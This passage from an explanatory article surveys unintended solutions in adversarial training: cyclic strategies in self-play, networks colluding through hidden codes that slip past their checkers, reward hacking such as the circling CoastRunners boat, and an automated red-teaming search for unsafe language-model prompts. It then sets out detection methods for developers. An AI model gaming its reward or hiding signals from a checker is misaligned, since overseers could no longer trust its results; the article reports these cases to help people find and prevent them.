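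Because the target moves, the result also depends on when training stops. The public-key code, for example, became readable when Alice and Bob trained further. A moving target doesn't explain every case, though. CycleGAN's hidden code persisted and became more effective as training continued.

### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

In the two-number game, the players circle a point that would suit them both. A more basic problem in some games is that no single strategy beats all the others. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) analysed this for games in which both players choose from the same set of agents.

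"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" calls a game transitive if every agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the result between two agents is the difference in their ratings, $f(v) - f(w)$. In such a game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them. In a cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each agent's wins and losses cancel out when averaged over all opponents. The paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

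In Colonel Blotto, one of their test games, strategies can easily beat one another in a circle. Each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there than the opponent. Whoever wins more areas wins the game. The division 6–0–4 beats 5–5–0 by winning the first and third areas. The division 0–4–6 beats 6–0–4 by winning the second and third, but loses to 5–5–0.

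Self-play can go round such a circle while appearing to improve. In another of their examples, each agent is a point in a disc, and $v$ beats $w$ by

$$v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

Suppose an agent starts at $(1, 0)$ in a sufficiently large disc and repeatedly takes a gradient step against its current self, with step size 0.1. It follows a mirror image of the spiral in the two-number game. Each new version beats the one before it. The first 31 also beat the original agent, but the 32nd loses to it.

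Balduzzi and colleagues compared four training methods in Blotto and a related game. Self-play did worst in both games when they judged it only by its final agent. The other three methods keep a population of agents and train new ones against mixtures of them. When they also kept every earlier version from self-play, it slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Blotto, though it still came last in the other game. Part of self-play's weakness was therefore that it discarded useful strategies.

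Go fits this account well, since KataGo beats human professionals, who beat the cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo. KataGo's rating describes only the transitive part of its play. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems to lose to everything may belong to a circle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

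The theory doesn't directly cover GANs, because the generator and the discriminator have different roles and can't swap places. Metz and colleagues' comparison of mode collapse to rock-paper-scissors is therefore only an analogy. Hide-and-seek also has two different roles, and its main sequence of strategies seems to progress more than cycle. The hiders kept building shelters as they learned to lock ramps and then spare boxes.

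### Components that help each other

Two components can collude only if they gain from the same outcome and one can influence or recognise the other. This becomes a problem when the designers rely on those components to check each other. In CycleGAN, one generator's reconstruction was supposed to test the other's translation. In PAIRED, the adversary was supposed to give both players equally difficult tasks. Dharna and colleagues conclude that agents rewarded for collaborating can collude if they are able to identify each other.

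Alice and Bob behave much like CycleGAN's generators. In each pair, the two networks share a loss and develop a private code that lets one recover what the other received. People don't call it collusion in Alice and Bob's case because their designers wanted it. Both pairs learn to cooperate by the same mechanism, so it is difficult to prevent the unwanted code without also preventing the intended one.

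A shared gradient makes such codes especially easy to learn. Write $m = F(x)$ for the map that CycleGAN makes from a photograph, and $L$ for the difference between the photograph and the reconstruction $G(m)$. The gradient that trains $F$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_F} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial G}\cdot\frac{\partial G}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_F}.$$

The middle factor measures how $G$'s output responds to each pixel of the map. The gradient therefore identifies which tiny changes would improve the reconstruction, and $F$ learns to make them while $G$ learns to respond to them. Chu and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever a loss passes the output of one network through another. They say that common designs such as ordinary GANs and perceptual losses, which compare images using a network's internal features, need careful analysis for this reason.

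PAIRED's adversary and antagonist had no such direct link and shared only a reward. They would have had to find a way to cooperate by trial and error, which is slower, but the lack of a direct link evidently does not always prevent cooperation.

The Challenger and Solver in Language Self-Play failed in a different way. Neither helped the other, but both depended on the same flawed judge.

### Whether opposition is to blame

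Networks also find unintended solutions when nothing opposes them. Dharna and colleagues retell the example of an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

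The training method doesn't seem to matter much either. Long before the humanoid robot slid along on its hips, an evolutionary algorithm had found a way for a six-legged robot to move upside down without using its feet. Dharna and colleagues take such parallels as evidence that reward hacking isn't specific to one kind of optimisation. Opposed objectives therefore can't be the general cause of specification gaming, but they do change which solutions survive.

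CycleGAN illustrates this most clearly. Without the discriminators, the two generators could achieve a perfect cycle loss by returning every image unchanged, which anyone looking at the output would notice immediately. The discriminators ruled out this shortcut, because an aerial photograph doesn't look like a map, but left the one they failed to detect. Training against an adversary leaves only the flaws that adversary doesn't catch. By contrast, a burning boat going round in circles is easy to spot, because nothing in its training penalised obvious cheating.

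An opponent also gives an agent continuing reason to change its strategy. Once the boat agent had found its lagoon, it had little reason to do anything else until a person changed the reward. In hide-and-seek, competition led the seekers to discover box surfing and then led the hiders to develop a defence against it, which shows that opposition can remove loopholes as well as reveal them.

Training against an opponent that learns too also changes what a score measures. The boat agent's 20% advantage over people measures the same thing throughout training, but Eve's error rate depends on how good Eve is at that moment.

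Finally, an opponent is a learned system with weaknesses to exploit, though a search can also exploit a network that isn't learning. In Rainbow Teaming, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, researchers searched for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, and used a fixed classifier to score the responses. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe, and these false successes filled the collection of prompts. A judge that compared responses worked better than the score. But the second network can become a partner, as CycleGAN's $G$ did, only if it is learning too.

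### Whether a careful analysis would have predicted the results

Some researchers find these outcomes unsurprising after working through the objective. Chu and colleagues took this view of CycleGAN's hidden signal, and other results support it. A few lines of algebra show why the two-number game spirals, and a similarly short calculation shows that PAIRED can reward favouritism.

The argument is weaker when the gap lies outside the objective. Dharna and colleagues point out that the CoastRunners reward led to circling only because of the course's layout and reappearing targets. With a slightly different layout, the agent would probably have raced normally, so nobody could have predicted the circling from the reward alone.

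Researchers can miss a loophole even in an environment they have used to test many agents. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. One agent appeared to succeed in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, but it had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and the reward function counted any monster that looked like the Oracle as the Oracle. Earlier agents had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

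Researchers also have to repeat the analysis whenever the setup changes. Under PAIRED's reward formula, the adversary could not favour one agent over the other in the mazes, but it could once it was able to act during an episode.

Hide-and-seek's designers wrote the reward and knew every object in the game, but they still wrongly expected ramp locking to be the final strategy. In Go, analysing KataGo's objective would not have revealed a problem, because the objective was to win, which is exactly what its developers wanted.

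Dharna and colleagues say that most experienced developers now expect reward functions to have loopholes, and recommend continuing to distrust an objective even after extensive testing. That expectation is reasonable, but it is too general to predict particular strategies. For example, someone who knew that a simulator probably had exploitable faults could not have predicted from that alone that seekers would ride boxes across the floor.

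## How to anticipate and detect unintended solutions

Nobody can foresee every strategy a network might find, but developers can look for loopholes before training and for exploits during and after it. Every check misses some kinds of failure, so a careful project needs several.

### Before training

The first step in anticipating unintended solutions is to write down the solution that should minimise the loss, then look for others that would score just as well. It helps to work out the score for a few degenerate solutions, in which a component copies its input, always gives the same output or makes the task impossible. Checking the impossible case reveals, for example, that a network rewarded for designing levels that an agent fails can earn the highest possible reward by walling off the goal.

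Next, designers can compare the information that each component needs with the information it should have. CycleGAN's second generator, for instance, needed roof colours that an ordinary map doesn't show. If the loss can fall only when a component receives information it shouldn't have, training rewards passing that information through a hidden channel. Components can also have too much information, as PAIRED's adversary did if it could tell the two robots apart.

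Developers can list the components that gain from the same outcome, especially where the design relies on one to check another. They can also list the rules that the environment doesn't enforce. In hide-and-seek, for example, nothing stopped the hiders from pushing the immobilised seekers. For each rule, developers can either enforce it in the simulator or accept that agents may break it.

This review takes a few hours and no computation. It can't find faults that nobody knows about, such as the one behind box surfing, or a weakness like KataGo's, which didn't come from the objective.

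### Results between checkpoints

Researchers should save copies of every network at regular intervals during training and hold some adversaries out of training. If a network keeps improving against its current opponent but not against the held-out adversaries, it is probably specialising. The held-out adversaries should come from several independent runs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' flaws.

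The saved copies can also play each other. The table gives invented win rates for three checkpoints from one self-play run.

| Checkpoint | Against Early | Against Middle | Against Late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | – | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Middle | 60% | – | 10% | 35% |
| Late | 40% | 90% | – | 65% |

Each checkpoint beats the one before it, but Early beats Late. The averages hide this cycle, and training seems to be going well because Late has the highest average. The averages also depend on which opponents are in the table. With five copies of Early instead of one, Middle would have the highest average, at 52%. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives this dependence as one reason not to rely on rankings from match results.

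Detecting a cycle takes many games. After 100 games, an observed win rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 70%. Narrowing the error to about 5 points takes 400 games per pairing, so testing all 190 pairings of 20 checkpoints would require 76,000 games.

If the two sides have different roles, the table should pair every adversary with every version of the defender. Tseng and colleagues did this for their nine rounds of attack and defence in Go. Three versions of KataGo seemed robust because the adversaries trained against them won relatively few games. However, the last adversary beat every version, even when KataGo searched deeply. The researchers concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Testing each version only against its own adversary would have made those three versions look more robust than they were.

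Developers can test components that cooperate by swapping partners between independent training runs. If one CycleGAN's photograph generator restored fine details from its own partner's maps, but not from equally good maps made by another CycleGAN, that would suggest that the original pair shared a private code.

A results table can't reveal a strategy that none of the saved networks uses. Copies of KataGo, for instance, could all misjudge circular groups without any of them playing the strategy that exploits this. Scores can also stay normal while behaviour changes, so someone should regularly read the outputs or watch the games, including the highest-scoring ones. This would quickly reveal a model that answers everything in Python, but not a signal too faint for people to see.

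### Testing with fresh adversaries

When training ends, freeze the network and train new adversaries against it. Abadi and Andersen's retrained Eves and the attacks on KataGo both used this approach, and multi-step attacks on image classifiers apply the same principle without training a new network. A full test has five steps:

1. Before starting, decide what counts as a successful attack, such as winning most games when the defender uses its normal amount of search.
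2. Check that the adversary can find a known flaw, for example by training it against a cipher that leaks.
3. Train adversaries that differ in architecture, in the information they receive, in their task and in their starting parameters.
4. Keep increasing the training budget until the results level off, and report success at each budget.
5. If an attack works, fix the weakness and start again with new adversaries.

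The check against a known flaw matters because an adversary that finds nothing may be a poor one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a similar check for verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of networks. Its designers deliberately gave some networks flaws that standard attacks have trouble finding, so a verifier that declares one of these networks safe probably has a bug.

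The adversary's starting parameters can affect which attack it finds. Tseng and colleagues started several adversaries from one that had mastered the cyclic attack, and these found further cyclic attacks. The gift attack came from an adversary that started from an earlier copy, which the researchers had chosen to encourage exploration. But another adversary that started from the same copy found a cyclic attack, so starting from an earlier copy doesn't guarantee a new kind of attack.

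An attack given enough computation can also succeed without revealing a particular weakness. For example, someone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computation their attack used, and looked for an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to players KataGo would beat.

Training new adversaries takes a lot of compute, and they find only failures that their objective rewards. An adversary trained to win at hide-and-seek is not rewarded for exposing box surfing as a fault, and may learn it too.

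### What a series of failed attacks proves

A single success proves that a weakness exists, but failures prove much less. Suppose that each new adversary of a given kind has the same chance $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ adversaries all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

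Abadi and Andersen trained five adversaries against each cipher, which gives a bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$. Even if all five fail, the chance that another of the same kind would succeed could be as high as 45%. The same formula gives the 53% that Pan calculated from four successful training runs.

| Adversaries that all failed | Upper bound on the chance that the next succeeds |
|---|---|
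| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Playing more games with the same adversaries doesn't improve this bound. If five adversaries each lose 1,000 games, their win rate is almost certainly below 0.1%, but the tester has still sampled only five adversaries. If all five started from the same partly trained network, they may also fail for the same reason, and would then count as fewer than five independent samples. Most importantly, the bound applies only to adversaries of the same design and budget.

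Lowering the bound to 5% could take more compute than training the original system. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries stopped improving after 1,401 processor-days. Training 59 adversaries like it would take about 83,000, nearly four times their estimate for training KataGo. For systems of this size, it usually makes more sense to try a few very different adversaries than many similar ones.

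### Exploitability and its lower bounds

The ideal fresh adversary would play a best response to the frozen network. Exploitability measures how much such an adversary could gain. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $u_1$ and $u_2 = -u_1$ be the players' average payoffs when they use strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The exploitability of the pair is

$$e(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2')\Big].$$

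Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who switched to paper every time would win half the games and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25, so the exploitability is 0.25. A tester who tried only an opponent that always plays rock would see about as many wins as losses and find no weakness. No adversary can do better than the best response, so a trained adversary's gains give only a lower bound on exploitability.

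An exact calculation has to cover the whole game. *NashDreamer* (2026) queries the trained network in every situation a player could distinguish, then works backwards through the game tree to find the best reply to the network's choices. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) released exact calculations for five large games. An exact calculation is impossible for Go because it has around $10^{170}$ decision points.

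Timbers and colleagues trained approximate best responses and compared them with exact ones in games where the exact ones were known. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, their adversary found 86% of the gain available against random moves. In a version of Texas hold'em with restricted bets, it found 99% of the gain available against random moves but only 69% against a player who always calls. A method built on poker knowledge found 65% against random moves and 99% against the player who always calls. Neither attacker was better overall, which is a good reason to use more than one type.

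Ordinary matches can greatly understate an agent's weakness. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium strategy won an average of 0.72 points per game against an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The best possible strategy against that agent would have averaged 2.39, slightly more than the best possible strategy against a player making random moves.

Exploitability is a limited measure even when researchers can calculate it. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also reporting how much training it takes to learn the winning response. Exploitability also depends entirely on the stated payoff, so agents in hide-and-seek could reach a perfect equilibrium and still use an unintended strategy, such as riding boxes across the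 floor.

### Training against a pool of opponents

Developers can also use adversaries during training. Training against only the newest adversary can let old weaknesses return, so several methods keep a pool of them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, builds its pool in rounds. In each round, it tabulates how the agents in the pool perform against each other, finds an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks an agent from the pool, trains a new agent to beat the equilibrium's mixture of agents, and adds the new agent to the pool.

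For the three checkpoints in the table above, the equilibrium picks Early two thirds of the time, and Middle and Late one sixth of the time each. Against this mixture, Late wins

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 40\% + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 50\% = 50\%$$

of its games, counting games against itself as even, and the other two also come out at 50%. The next agent therefore trains mainly against Early, although Late has the best average.

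DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached a top human level in StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a pool of agents called a league. The league contained frozen past versions of agents, as well as "exploiter" agents that trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league.

In a finite game, PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium if every new agent is an exact best response, though it may have to add a huge number of agents first. This guarantee doesn't hold for trained agents, which may not be exact best responses. If a new agent can't beat the mixture of existing agents, the pool may be close to equilibrium, or the new agent may be poorly trained.

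Training against a pool of opponents also doesn't always beat simpler training. In more than 7,000 training runs on games with hidden information, Rudolph and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning did at least as well as methods based on either double oracle, the idea behind PSRO, or fictitious play, in which agents respond to their opponents' average past behaviour. Keeping a population did help in Balduzzi and colleagues' simpler games. Each round of PSRO requires another training run and more matches, and the pool still can't prepare an agent for strategies that no member of the pool uses.

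### Disturbing channels and removing components

Fresh adversaries are less useful when two components are passing each other information, since neither is trained to beat the other. Disturbing the suspected channel is a more direct test, as Chu and colleagues did when they added noise to CycleGAN's maps and compressed them. Testers can then compare how much the disturbance affects the suspicious ability and the intended one. If noise leaves a map readable but ruins the reconstruction, the reconstruction depended on something other than the map's visible content.

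These tests take minutes and need no retraining, but each type of disturbance detects only certain codes. CycleGAN's signal survived smooth noise much better than random changes to individual pixels. A code could also use visible features, such as the choice between two equally good ways to draw a road, and faint noise of any kind would not reveal it.

Removing a component can show whether a behaviour depends on it. For instance, removing StyleGAN's normalisation eliminated the droplet-like artefacts in its images. The test may require a complete training run for each component, and it can miss a dependence when several components have the same effect, as StyleGAN2's sources of position information did.

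### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network computes its outputs. They have had mixed results with adversarially trained networks. Coutinho and colleagues could read CryptoNet's flawed ciphers as formulas because they had designed the network to allow this. Researchers searched KataGo's internal layers only after an adversary had exposed a weakness.

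Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a less obvious failure by examining the layers of the neural network behind Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by self-play. To see which move ranked highest at each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and converted the remaining signal into move probabilities. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer had solved but the full network got wrong. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

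In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The researchers found that its last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they shifted the network's internal signals away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles, which is good evidence that the preference affects the choice of move. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, so any push towards risk would probably help, and the result doesn't show that the change would improve the network's play in general.

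An ordinary test would have recorded the same puzzles as failures without revealing that the network had found the answers and then discarded them. The method needs specialist work for each architecture and a supply of problems with known solutions. It can't recover an answer that no layer contains, and KataGo's layers may not contain the right answers for circular groups. Leela normally combines its network with a search, so a mistake by the network alone doesn't show that an opponent could exploit the complete program.

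### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification aims to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given range. Many verifiers calculate limits on each layer's values and split the range when those limits are too loose. For example, suppose a verifier has to prove that $f(x) = x - \max(0, x)$ never exceeds 0.5 for $x$ between −1 and 1. Treating the two terms separately gives an upper limit of $1 - 0 = 1$, which is too high. Splitting the range at 0 fixes this, because the function equals $x$ when $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise, so it never exceeds 0. However, each split creates more cases to check, and a large network may need an enormous number of splits.

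Kaulen and colleagues report on an annual competition for verifiers in which one of the tests uses a GAN. The GAN's generator receives a distance and four noise values, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. The discriminator then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every input in a small range. Such a proof would rule out sudden failures within that range, but it relies on the discriminator's estimate. The same proof could succeed if the generator had learned to encode the distance in a faint pattern without drawing a vehicle.

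The competition also includes image classifiers that their developers had trained against multi-step attacks. These classifiers have fewer than 80,000 parameters because this type of network is difficult to verify. Verifiers have to prove that changing each colour value by up to one brightness level can't alter the label. By comparison, Wong and colleagues trained classifiers to withstand changes of eight levels.

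In the main part of the 2025 competition, the best verifier settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. However, three of the seven verifiers produced a total of 62 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Some counterexamples violated the stated condition on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules, under which a counterexample can now overturn another verifier's proof only if it violates the condition exactly in a fixed software environment. This makes the judging reproducible, but many proofs still assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The 2026 competition allowed six hours in total for 21 GAN problems, an average of about 17 minutes each.

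A verifier can also check only conditions that someone has stated. It is easy to state that a label shouldn't change, but nobody has a formula for the condition that a map contains no hidden photograph. In Go, a proof about single positions wouldn't be enough, because the cyclic attack unfolds over more than a hundred moves.
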